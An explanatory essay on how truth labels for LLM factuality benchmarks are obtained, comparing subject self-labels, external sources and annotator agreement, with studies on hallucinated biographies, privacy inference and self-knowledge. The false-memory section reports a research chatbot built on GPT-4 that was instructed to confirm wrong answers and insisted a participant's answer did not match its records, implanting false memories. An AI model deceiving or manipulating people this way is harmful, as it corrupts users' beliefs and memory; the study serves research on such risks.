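# Ground truth for factuality evaluation: the person described, external sources and annotator agreement

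## What a truth label is and where it can come from

Factuality evaluation measures how much of a generated text is true. The text usually comes from a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of writing to produce new text on request. These models write fluently about people, places and events, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a false claim that a model states as fact a hallucination. To compare how often models hallucinate, they build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Every score depends on an earlier decision about which claims are true. Researchers call the outcome of that decision the ground truth, but it is less certain than the name suggests, because whoever made the decision could have made a mistake.

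### From a text to a score

Biographies are a common test case, because a life story contains many particulars that someone can check. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out a procedure that evaluators still use. They ask a model for a short biography of a named person. Someone then splits the answer into short sentences that each carry one piece of information. Min and colleagues call these "atomic facts", which is an odd name for things that may be false; "claim" is safer. A checker gives each claim a truth label, the verdict that evaluators record and treat as correct from then on. The score of one text is a fraction:

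score = number of claims with the label "supported" ÷ number of all claims

If 15 of a biography's 20 claims are supported, it scores 75%. The model's score is the average over the texts it wrote, excluding requests it declined.

*It's All Training* (2026) uses a second language model, called an LLM judge, for both splitting and checking. For a question about the Roman general Scipio Africanus, the judge splits the answer into claims, such as that he was a statesman or that he lived from 236 to 183 BCE, compares each with his Wikipedia article, and labels it "Supported", "Contradicted" or "Inconclusive". Only "Supported" claims add to the score, so a claim the article doesn't address affects the score the same way as one it contradicts.

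A text has to be split into claims that a checker can judge true or false on their own. "He was 25 years old" fails this test because the checker can't tell who "he" is. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, point out that "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails too, since he was 25 for only one year. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes. Under the splitting instructions in *TriQua* (2026), the splitter keeps only objective statements about the world that are in theory verifiable, and discards advice and remarks such as "Here is the summary". The splitter must also keep every "not" attached to its verb so that a true denial doesn't become a false assertion.

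Even a faithful split can change the score. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that two splitters that cut the same text into different numbers of claims produce different scores. For example, a text with three true claims and one false one scores 75%. If a finer splitter cuts one of the true claims into three, the text has five true claims out of six and scores 83%.

The fraction also weighs all claims equally, so an invented prize counts no more than a wrong middle name. It measures only what a model wrote, so a model that makes three safe claims about each person can score higher than one that makes thirty useful ones.

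### Truth and support

The word "supported" in the formula is deliberate. A claim is supported if a given source states or implies it, which is different from being factually correct, or true of the world. Rashkin and colleagues offer a simple test for whether a source P supports a claim s, which is whether an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately leave aside whether P is right.

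A claim in a summary can be true even though the source document doesn't support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article didn't give the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly placed it in 2016, as did the summary written by the BBC's own journalist. Maynez and colleagues call the model's addition a "factual hallucination" because they use "hallucination" for anything in a summary that the document doesn't support, whether or not it is true. Some benchmarks also use this wider sense, so readers who see the word in a table of results have to check which sense is meant.

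*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the two standards as rules for a whole answer. Let R be the reference, the text a checker compares the answer against.

- By the standard of support, the answer fails if it contains at least one claim that R does not support.
- By the standard of factual correctness, the answer fails if it contains at least one claim that R contradicts, or at least one specific, checkable claim that is false.

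The first rule fails the summary because it includes "2016", but the second accepts the year. The rules differ in how they treat claims that the source omits but does not contradict.

One reason to label statements by whether a source supports them, rather than by whether they are true, is that support is often what people want. A summary of a contract, for example, should contain what is in the contract. Min and colleagues also argue that because sources conflict, the truth of a statement should depend on a source that the reader trusts. This policy is workable, but when the trusted source has a person's birth year wrong, a model that repeats the error gains a point and a model that gives the right year loses one.

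### Labels that repeat and labels that are right

Social scientists who measure things that are hard to observe, such as intelligence or social class, distinguish between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it is correct. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) applies this distinction to labels.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes each ruler reading of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But if someone has sawn the first two centimetres off the ruler, every reading is two centimetres higher than it would have been. The readings agree with one another as well as before, and averaging a thousand of them removes most of the random error but leaves the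 result two centimetres too high. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) classes random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors, such as the one from the cut ruler, as a problem of validity.

Annotators can agree perfectly on a truth label that is wrong. For example, three annotators might look up the year of someone's doctorate on the same departmental web page and all copy a typing error. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can also agree on a wrong label because they share a mistaken assumption or read a vague instruction in the same way. James (2026) adds in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement.

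Suppose each claim has exactly one right label, true or false. When two annotators give a claim opposite labels, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 10% of the claims, their label error rates (the share of labels that are wrong) must therefore average at least 5%. Full agreement doesn't show whether the labels are right, because the annotators may both be right about every claim or both be wrong about every claim.

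### Three label sources

The most direct way to find out whether a text about a person is true is to ask that person. In *MonperrusBench*, the software researcher Monperrus (2026) asks many models for his own biography and marks the false statements. He has good reasons for doing this. Public sources can be wrong or incomplete, and he can check details that no database holds. He is also not widely known, so asking about him is more like asking about an ordinary person than asking about a celebrity would be. A first-hand label is one that the subject gives from their own knowledge. Monperrus calls the resulting ground truth "perfect", which is a stronger claim than "first-hand" and needs separate justification.

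An external source is a document or database outside the generated text, such as an encyclopaedia, a register, a search result or a list of reference answers. Its great advantage is that anyone who doubts a label can repeat the check by opening the same page. An LLM judge can also check thousands of claims without anyone having to contact the people described, which is impossible anyway when they are dead. However, a source does not cover every claim, and the evaluator has to assume that it does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in describing their method.

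The remaining option is to give the same claims to several annotators and keep the label on which they agree, or have them settle their differences by discussion or by a further judge (adjudication). A second and third reader catch slips that the first made when tired or skimming. A team can also calculate agreement without knowing the truth, which Harvey and colleagues think accounts for much of its popularity. The usual statistic is kappa, which corrects agreement for the amount expected by chance. But annotators who have never met the subject have to learn about that person's life from somewhere, nearly always an external source, and their agreement is then a check on how carefully they read it.

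### Six claims about one researcher

The following example, in which the person, institute and prize are invented, shows how much the choice matters. A user asks a model about Marit Oskelund, a soil chemist who used to work at the Nordmark Institute. She is not famous and has no encyclopaedia article. The model answers that she was born on 14 March 1979, took her doctorate in 2008, won the Halden Prize, keeps bees, left the institute over a funding dispute, and is a generous mentor.

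| Claim | Can the subject settle it? | Can an external source settle it? | Can several annotators settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 14 March 1979 | Yes, from her own papers | Only a civil register, which may be closed to the public | Only with access to the register |
| Doctorate in 2008 | Yes | Yes, the library catalogue entry for her thesis | Yes, from the catalogue |
| Won the Halden Prize | Yes | Yes, the foundation's complete list of winners | Yes, from the list |
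| Keeps bees | Yes | No, nobody has written it down | No |
| Left over a funding dispute | Partly: she knows her reasons as she now sees them | Partly: a resignation letter would give the reason she stated | No, they could agree only on what a letter contains |
| A generous mentor | No | No | No, they could agree only on an opinion |

A complete list of the prize's winners settles whether she won, because if her name is missing, she did not. No one keeps a complete list of beekeepers, so failing to find her on the web doesn't settle whether she keeps bees.

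Suppose that Oskelund labels the claims herself. Of the first five, she marks the prize false and the other four true, and she leaves the sixth blank. The text scores four out of five, or 80%. An evaluator who has only the library catalogue and the list of winners finds the doctorate supported, the prize contradicted and the other four claims inconclusive. The score is then one out of six, or 17%, which rises to one out of two, or 50%, if the evaluator drops the inconclusive claims. Three careful annotators with the same two records would also arrive at 17%, with a kappa of 1. The model's text is the same in every case, and the arithmetic is correct. The 17% measures how much of the biography the two records support, which is a poor guide to how much of it is true.

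The claims are also hard to label for different reasons. Harvey and colleagues distinguish plain error, where an annotator did not follow the instructions, from ambiguity, impossibility and subjectivity. The claim about the doctorate would be ambiguous if Oskelund had defended her thesis in December and received the degree in January, because two careful people could choose different years. A clearer instruction would fix this. The claim about the bees is impossible to label for anyone who has only public records. Better instructions would not help, so the evaluator needs other data or has to drop the claim.

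"A generous mentor" is subjective and may have no single true label. A student who remembers the mentor spending long evenings on a draft and another who remembers waiting a month for a reply can both know all the facts and still disagree about the word "generous". In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) ask whether Ed ate a sandwich if he ate a burrito. Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued for yes, and careful relabelling will not resolve the disagreement. Bowman and Dahl treat such legitimate disagreement as a separate problem from careless labels and unclear guidelines.

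Oskelund cannot settle whether she is generous on her own authority either, because generosity depends partly on how her students fared. A splitter that keeps only objective claims would delete the sentence before anyone had to label it. That removes an ambiguous item from the score but leaves unchecked a remark that a reader might well act on. An evaluator could instead replace the sentence with "Two of her former students have called her generous" and phone the students to check. That claim can be labelled true or false, but it is not the claim in the model's output.

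## Labels from the person the text is about

In the invented example, Marit Oskelund labelled five claims about herself from her own knowledge. Monperrus did the same with biographies of himself written by real models. He sent every model the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" through the companies' programming interfaces, with no other instructions. Where a model allowed it, he set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. Each model's result is the number of statements he marked as false in its biography.

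He collected the answers between April 2025 and February 2026. His table has 33 models:

| False claims | Number of models | Which |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | Among them GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 1 | 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 | 5 | GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 1B |
| 4 | 5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Grok 3, o1-mini, DeepSeek V3.1 |
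| 5 | 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Molmo 2 8B |
| 7 | 4 | GPT-4, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B |
| 8 | 1 | Kimi K2 |
| 9 | 1 | Grok 4 |
| 10 or more | 1 | gpt-oss-20b |

Newer models have superseded the ones Monperrus tested, so his ranking is mainly of historical interest. His method is still worth examining because he claims "absolute certainty" for its labels.

Martin Monperrus is a convenient subject because he knows of nobody else with his name, so a model can't give a true statement about some other Martin Monperrus. He is less representative of ordinary people, because he has a doctoral thesis, research papers and software tools, and models have much less text to learn from about most people.

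### What the counts measure

The longest biography, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano. The longest had the most false claims and the shortest had none. Monperrus didn't count the true claims, so his table doesn't show how much of this difference comes from accuracy rather than length.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting each claim wrong, independently of the others. If it writes five claims, the chance that all are true is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. If it writes forty, the chance is 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500. The same model could therefore rank first or near the bottom, depending on how many claims it writes.

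One version of Qwen3 wrote nothing about Monperrus, replying that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. He accepts this reply as correct but calls it "a different kind of failure" and leaves the model out of the table. Some of the 13 models with no false claims may also have held back. Six of them are on his list of models that use first-person phrases such as "I don't have". Grok 4 is on the same list despite making nine false claims, so such a phrase alone doesn't show that a model was cautious. Reporting the number of true claims alongside the number of false ones would have settled which models held back.

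Each model answered only one question about one man, so a gap of two or three errors could easily be luck. Luck could also explain the tie at two false claims, which looks odd because it's hard to believe that a model as tiny as Gemma 3 1B contains as much information about him as GPT-5.1.

Labellers may also differ on what counts as one error. Monperrus attributes four mistakes to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and three of them are the wrong year, university and topic for the same doctorate. Another labeller might have counted those three as one false sentence.

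The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The abstract mentions 29 models, but the table has 33. GPT-4 has eight false claims in the text and seven in the table. The abstract also includes the "gpt-5 family" among the models that made no errors, although GPT-5.1 made two. These discrepancies don't change the broad picture, but they do bear on the word "perfect", because a man can know his own life perfectly and still miscount. To produce the published number, he has to read each biography attentively, decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and keep a tally.

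### What only the person knows

A stranger could have caught most of the errors Monperrus lists by checking outside sources, although he says such sources could not have given him the same certainty. Several models gave the wrong year for his doctorate (2007 or 2009 instead of 2008), the wrong university (Bordeaux or Lille instead of Rennes 1) or the wrong supervisor. A library's record of the thesis would normally settle all three. Three models credited him with a grant from the European Research Council, which publishes the names of the people it funds. Others credited him with software, but the papers about that software name its actual authors. His CV would show that the postdoctoral jobs at McGill and Gothenburg were invented.

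The clear exception is Grok 4's claim that he enjoys photography. He replies that he has many interests but photography isn't one of them. As with Oskelund's bees, no public record could have settled the matter. It is one error among several dozen. For the rest, his knowledge mainly saved time, because he could immediately recognise errors that might have taken a stranger a morning to find in catalogues.

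A biography drawn from public writing naturally contains mostly public facts. Private facts matter more when a model has private material to work from. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built a phone app called PRIVA-SEE to study this. With the owner's permission, the app collects ten photos, the contact list, calendar entries and the current location, and sends them to language models. The models return five statements about the owner, for example that he takes a certain medicine or belongs to a certain church. The researchers recruited 465 people in the United States, who rated each statement about themselves:

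- accurate: 48.8%
- somewhat accurate: 16.7%
- neither: 3.6%
- somewhat inaccurate: 13.1%
- extremely inaccurate: 17.8%

A third of these verdicts lie between plain true and plain false, so an evaluator who needs true-or-false labels has to choose a cutoff. The share of true statements is 66% if "somewhat accurate" counts as true and 49% if it doesn't.

The participants' explanations are the best argument for asking them. PRIVA-SEE told one user that they had a personal connection to a horse, probably as an owner or frequent rider. The photos showed the user's daughter standing next to a horse, and a checker with the same photos would probably have marked the statement as supported. Another user wrote, "My husband has a moderately high income. I do not." Mistaken assumptions about income made up a third of the inaccuracies that Radway and colleagues found in the explanations, and many came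 from assuming that someone who lives in a rich area must be rich. Wrong dates made up 19%, as when a user had once been involved in something but no longer was.

Nearly a quarter of the statements were about the user "or someone close to them", which inflates the models' accuracy figure. "You or someone close to you has a medical condition related to rheumatoid arthritis" is true of many people, and a user with a large family may have trouble ruling it out, because first-hand knowledge helps less when a claim is partly about other people.

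### People with little public record

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) studied people who are not public figures. They recruited 303 EU residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and had them judge what OpenAI's GPT-4o associates with their names.

The participants used LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), a browser-based tool. A participant types in a full name, picks three attributes from a list of 50, such as eye colour, employer or phone number, and enters the true values. LMP2 then sends GPT-4o unfinished sentences like "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" and instructs it to correct the last word. The last two letters are either the start of the true value or one of 20 random pairs, and each sentence comes in up to five wordings. LMP2 pools the answers and shows the participant the values that GPT-4o produced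 most often and with the highest probability. The participant says whether the top value is right.

Participants judged 45% of the top guesses correct. The average hides a very wide spread:

| Attribute | Participants who chose it | Top guess correct | Had seen or put it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
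| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% | 65% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Weight | 41 | 24% | 10% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

The attributes at the top have few possible values, and a name often reveals them. Someone called Giulia is probably a woman who speaks Italian. Among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, 50% of guesses were right, against 28% among those who thought it didn't. Eight participants checked the number of people they had killed, and the guess was right for seven of them, presumably because the number was zero.

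GPT-4o's guesses were right 61% of the time for facts that participants had seen or put online, and 32% of the time for other facts. This gap is consistent with GPT-4o having learned the facts from the web, but it also reflects how easy the facts are to guess. Gender is usually online and easy to guess from a name, so it raises the figure for online facts whether or not the model read anything about the person. Occupation lowers that figure, because 83% of the participants who chose it had seen or put it online, but GPT-4o got only 7% of occupations right.

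LMP2 probably helped GPT-4o with some attributes by giving it the first two letters of the true value. Staufer and Morehouse were impressed that GPT-4o did well on less common values such as blue eyes, which it would have missed by always guessing brown. But the random letter pairs always include a vowel, so "bl" for blue or "br" for brown can only have come from the participant's answer. LMP2 compares each guess with what the model produces for an unnamed person, which should remove some of this help. However, it gives more weight to how often a value turns up, and a fragment like "bl" would make "blue" turn up often for anyone.

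The design made answers about other attributes worse. The instruction to correct the last word often reduced an answer to a single piece, so that "New York" became "New". Staufer and Morehouse report that dates were affected too, so the 4% for date of birth isn't reliable. For both reasons, subtracting 45% from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate. GPT-4o was completing fragments on instruction, which is very different from writing freely about someone.

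Still, the study obtained truth labels for hundreds of people whom no encyclopaedia covers, and the participants could use judgement, which a script can't. When Staufer and Morehouse tested models on famous people, they scored the answers automatically against Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5 gave Susan Rice's degree as "doctorate", which she would surely have accepted, but the script marked it wrong because the database had "Doctor of Philosophy".

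However, the participants mostly avoided testing the most private facts. In a survey of 155 other people, respondents said that a model producing their phone number or medical condition would be among their greatest concerns. When participants could choose what to test, fewer than 3% chose either. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they hesitated to probe such facts and were drawn to the harmless alternatives on the same screen. Labels are therefore scarcest for the facts that only the person described could have labelled.

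Staufer and colleagues raise another difficulty in their follow-up: many attributes have several true values or change over time. A person can have two employers, or may have moved house last month. A participant who sees a former employer at the top of the list has to decide whether to count it as correct, and two honest participants might decide differently.

### Errors that sound right

Writers are in a similar position when a model summarises their work. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine writers, who contributed 25 of their own short stories. None of the stories had appeared online, so the models couldn't have been trained on a summary or a review. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarised the stories, and each writer judged the summaries of their own. The writers gave full marks for faithfulness to the story to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of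 Claude's and 8% of Llama's. These models are long out of date, so the kinds of mistakes they made are more interesting than the percentages.

One story ends with its narrator on a mountain and the words "The cold settled into me". The writer meant that the narrator dies there, but in the summary the narrator decides to stay at the summit. Another summary described a character's relationship with her mother as difficult, when the two were close and the difficulty was the mother's cancer. Both summaries read well. A careful reader might also have caught these errors by spending an hour checking the stories, but the writers caught them quickly and could explain what they had meant where the text was ambiguous.

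Subbiah and colleagues also tried to replace the writers with LLM judges. Claude gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, compared with 27% from the writers, and its ratings had almost no correlation with theirs (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). GPT-4's ratings did better, with a correlation of 0.37. The researchers also tried FABLES, which uses a language model to check a summary claim by claim. All three summarizing models scored about 99%. If each claim had an independent 99% chance of being right, about 60% of summaries with 50 claims would be flawless, but the writers found 8% of Llama's summaries flawless.

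Monperrus got much better results from LLM judges, but he gave them a much easier task. From the biographies he had already labelled, he compiled a master list of false statements. A judge received this list together with one biography, and had to point out which of the listed falsehoods occurred in it. He scored the judges by precision (the share of the judge's findings that were right), recall (the share of the known errors that it found) and a combination of the two:

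F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88, which gives an F1 of 0.93. The worst, GPT-4o mini, had an F1 of 0.29.

The judges only had to recognise a listed statement in different words, and models vary in how well they do this. The skill has little to do with knowing about Monperrus. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote his biography, it wrongly dated his doctorate to 2007 and invented the job at McGill, while GPT-4o mini made no false claims about him.

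The list is also incomplete. It includes 2007 and 2009 as wrong years for the doctorate, but if a new model wrote 2010, a judge that followed its instructions would find no match and wouldn't count the mistake. A list of true facts would work better here, because the judge could then reject every year except 2008. Monperrus acknowledges that his judges can't find new hallucinations, but he recommends them for estimating hallucination rates across many models. For a new model, the estimate would count only mistakes that earlier models had already made.

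### Labels that nobody else can check

Privacy concerns often prevent researchers from keeping the true facts and testing each new model against them. LMP2 leaves the true values in the participant's browser, and Staufer and Morehouse do not store the names. OpenAI receives the name and the two-letter fragments, and the researchers keep the participant's verdict on whether each guess was right. Participants have good reason to want this privacy, since the facts they test can include their religion or blood type.

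If a participant clicked "correct" by mistake, or accepted a guess that was only roughly right, no one can find the error later by comparing the guess with the true value. Staufer and Morehouse compared participants' answers about their age, gender and so on with what they had told Prolific earlier. This catches people who click at random, but it only compares one self-report with another, and it doesn't cover most of the 50 attributes. Researchers also can't run the same names through a newer model. To find out whether models have improved, they must recruit new people, and a change in the score may then come from the different participants rather than the models.

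Radway and colleagues went further and deleted the phone data as soon as the models had produced their statements. Their server deleted the statements once the phone had downloaded them, and each participant decided whether to share them. The researchers published a redacted sample, including a statement that one user has a tattoo on the left shoulder, but readers cannot check whether it is true.

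Monperrus gave up his privacy by making his name, birth year, thesis topic and supervisor's name public. Anyone can send his prompt to a new model and check those points, but they would have to ask him about any claim he hasn't covered. Later models can also train on the published answers, so a model released in 2027 that gives the correct year for his doctorate may have learned it from the benchmark.

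Asking people is also expensive. Radway and colleagues paid each participant $15 to rate five statements and answer other questions. That is $3 a statement, and about $7,000 for the whole study. Testing a second set of models would cost as much again. Monperrus works for free, but he is only one person, and he proposes adding other researchers with verifiable biographies.

Spending more money doesn't solve the problem of finding a second person to label whether a text about someone is true. Subbiah and colleagues report agreement among three language researchers, with a kappa of 0.51, and Radway and colleagues report 0.8 between two of their own team on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. These figures measure how consistently the annotators sorted errors and explanations into categories, such as "wrong person" or "wrong date", so they aren't evidence that the truth labels are sound.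 The annotators accepted the judgement of the writers and the phone owners that something was wrong.

An evaluator can check a subject's labels by asking for them twice. Monperrus could label the biographies again after two months, without looking at his old labels. A second round would expose careless reading, but not false or flattering memories, which he would probably repeat. To catch those, he needs someone else who was there. His former supervisor could confirm the thesis topic, and a close friend could confirm that he doesn't take photographs, but each knows only part of his life. An evaluator with 300 subjects would have to find such people for every subject.

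## How self-knowledge can mislead

Marit Oskelund, the invented soil chemist, does not remember being born, so she knows her birth date from her parents and her passport, much as a clerk at the civil register knows it from records. She has better access to other facts about herself, but its quality depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What she has that others lack | How she can go wrong |
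|---|---|---|---|
| Lived event | She defended her thesis in December | She was there | Memory loses details and picks up false ones |
| Fact learned from others | She was born on 14 March 1979 | Only easy access to the papers | Her parents or the papers were wrong |
| Present mental state | She is worried about her new job | She feels the worry | She misreads the feeling, or denies it |
| Character trait | She is creative | Years of her own thoughts | She can't watch herself from outside, and she cares about the answer |
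| Motive | She left over a funding dispute | She remembers deciding | She finds a reason afterwards |

When the person described learned a fact from someone else, her label is only as reliable as that source. If her father gave the register the wrong birth date and told her the same one, her label will match the register, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because both dates came from him.

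### Events she lived through

People can remember things that never happened, and a text can help them do it. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. One group received no misleading questions. A second filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which took a false detail for granted, such as the car the robbers came in (they had walked). A third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The fourth got them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to confirm and embellish wrong answers. All four groups then took the same memory test, and took it again a week later. These are the shares of the five false details that participants said they remembered:

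| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

One participant told the GPT-4 chatbot that they weren't sure whether any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that their answer did not match its records, and the participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

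Someone who labels her own biography is in a similar position, because she reads confidently stated false details just before judging whether they are true. Based on the experiment, we would expect her to accept some false claims that she would have rejected if she had not read the text first, which would raise the model's score.

The experiment doesn't show how often a generated biography will change its subject's memory. The participants had watched strangers for two and a half minutes, whereas Oskelund has probably thought about her thesis defence many times. Nobody argues with her, either, if she hesitates while reading a biography. Chan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight studies in which researchers tried to implant a memory of an invented event from the participants' own lives, and succeeded with 30.4% of the 423 participants. The rate was 46.1% when the suggestion included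 details about the participant, the participant had to imagine the event, and there was no photo of it. A generated biography is full of details about its subject, but nobody asks her to imagine the false parts. One reading would probably have a much smaller effect, mainly on memories of small, old matters such as which of two conferences came first. None of these experiments used a generated biography, so this is a guess.

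### Feelings and motives

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people make large mistakes about the experience they are having right now, even when they reflect calmly. Many psychologists already doubt that people know their own characters, or why they picked one pair of socks over another. Schwitzgebel extends this doubt to present feelings, which look like the safest case. He disagrees with Descartes, who thought that the results of introspection, the act of looking inward at one's own experience, survived when he doubted everything else.

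One of Schwitzgebel's examples is vision. The eye makes out fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, but most people he asks believe they see a fairly wide patch of their desk sharply at any one moment. Anyone can test this limit by staring straight ahead and moving an unseen playing card in from the side. The card has to come almost to the centre before its suit and value are readable. Schwitzgebel suspects people check whether the stapler is clear by looking at it, do the same with the pen, and conclude that both were clear all along. He admits that the card test shows what people can see, not what their experience is like, because the brain might fill in the rest.

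Another example is closer to the labeller's task. Schwitzgebel's wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He introspects, finds no anger and sincerely says so. He writes that he is usually wrong, because she is better at reading his face than he is at introspecting. A defender of introspection could reply that he was angry but didn't feel it, so he made no mistake about his experience. This matters to philosophers, but an evaluator can ignore it, because the claim "He is angry" is true whether or not he felt the anger, and he would be wrong to label it false.

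Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, defend people's beliefs about their own experience by separating two kinds of introspection. Roughly, a person can be aware of a pang, and can also be aware that the pang is anger. Evidence that people are bad at recognising the pang as anger need not show that they are bad at noticing the pang. But a truth label depends on naming the feeling correctly, so this defence does little to help the evaluator even if it succeeds. *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, a reply to Schwitzgebel, argues that his thesis is less of a problem than he claims for theories of knowledge in Descartes's tradition, but even if so, that doesn't make anyone's labels more accurate.

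An evaluator only needs to know whether anyone else would label the claim better, which is an easier question than the ones philosophers ask. Many of Schwitzgebel's hardest questions, such as whether joy always has the same core, never come up in a biography. He also grants that some judgements are hard to get wrong, such as that one is seeing red while looking at a red object in good light. "She is worried about her new job" is less obvious than that, but Oskelund still has a better chance of getting it right than a colleague who sees her at lunch.

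Motives are harder because they combine introspection with memory. Reviewing earlier research, Vazire and Mehl (2008) note in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* that people's access to their own thoughts can make matters worse by leading them to construct false reasons for what they did. Oskelund may sincerely remember leaving over funding, although she had started applying elsewhere after a quarrel with the director. She would probably accept a statement that she left over funding and reject one that mentioned the quarrel, which is more embarrassing. This is hard to test, on generated text or anything else, because hardly anyone writes down a motive at the time.

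### Traits that friends judge better

To find out who judges a person's character best, a researcher needs a measure of the character that is nobody's opinion. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, had 165 people rate themselves and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. She compared these with how the participants behaved in the laboratory. To measure anxiety, for example, she had them give a speech to a stern experimenter on what they liked and disliked about their own bodies, while a camera recorded signs such as nervous hand movements. She gives the results in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010):

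- For anxiety and self-esteem, participants were more accurate than their friends.
- For outward traits such as assertiveness, there was no difference.
- For intelligence and creativity, friends were more accurate.

Vazire's self–other knowledge asymmetry model holds that how well people know their own traits, compared with how well others know them, depends on how visible the trait is and how much people have at stake in it. People can judge their own worry better than their friends can, because friends can't see it. They have no such advantage in judging how talkative they are, since everyone can hear them talk. They are poor judges of their own intelligence because they have too much at stake to be impartial.

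Vazire's *Knowing Others and Being Known* reports that some people overrated their own intelligence and others underrated it, and that people's ratings of themselves on highly desirable traits had almost no relation to reality. Their friends often gave more flattering ratings than they gave themselves, but rated the most intelligent people highest. This is a problem for anyone who needs a true-or-false label. If a model writes of Oskelund, "She is highly intelligent", her own answer may be close to chance, while her friends will say yes too often.

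Later findings on creativity are more mixed. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, gave ability tests to 233 fourteen-year-olds and 215 eighteen-year-olds. Both the teenagers and their peers judged the teenagers' creativity and skill with numbers with some accuracy. In the younger group, only the peers could judge verbal intelligence. *Believing in one's abilities*, a review of several such studies, also finds that people often can't judge their own verbal intelligence, but that they know more than others do about their skill in dealing with people. Whether an evaluator should rely on the person or their peers therefore depends on the ability.

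People are only modestly accurate about their everyday habits too. Vazire and Mehl first asked 61 people how well a person's own ratings and other people's ratings would predict 25 everyday behaviours. The respondents expected self-ratings to be better for every behaviour except laughing, where they expected no real difference. The researchers then recruited 80 students, who rated how much they did such things compared with the average person. The students' friends, parents and partners rated them too. For four days the students wore a recorder that switched itself on for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes, producing about 300 usable recordings per student.

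Across 20 behaviours, the students' ratings correlated with the recordings at 0.26 on average, and so did the ratings from people close to them. To put this in terms of labels, suppose that the ratings and the recorded behaviour both follow a bell curve. The chance that they fall on the same side of the average is then

1/2 + arcsin(0.26) ÷ π ≈ 58%

where guessing would give 50%. Four days are a small sample of a life, so the students were probably more accurate than this about their usual behaviour. They also had to know how much other people do these things. Still, "She spends more time on the phone than most people" is exactly the sort of harmless sentence that an evaluator would trust a subject to label.

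The students beat their friends and relatives clearly on one behaviour, arguing. The friends and relatives did better on attending class and talking one-on-one.

### Statements that fit almost anyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, the psychologist Forer (1949) describes giving his 39 students a questionnaire about their hobbies and ambitions and promising each of them a personality sketch. A week later, each student received a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book. The students marked each statement true or false, or put a question mark if they couldn't tell.

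On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. The usual formula for scoring a generated biography would have given the astrology book 78%. All but one student agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic.

Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after a circus owner who tried to have a little something for everybody. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, argue that people accept many such statements because the statements fit. Nearly everyone is self-critical at times, so "true" is the right label for a statement that says so, and people can usually spot false feedback when it is specific. On this view, Forer's students were not fools, but an evaluator would be wrong to take the 78% as a sign that the writer knew something about the person.

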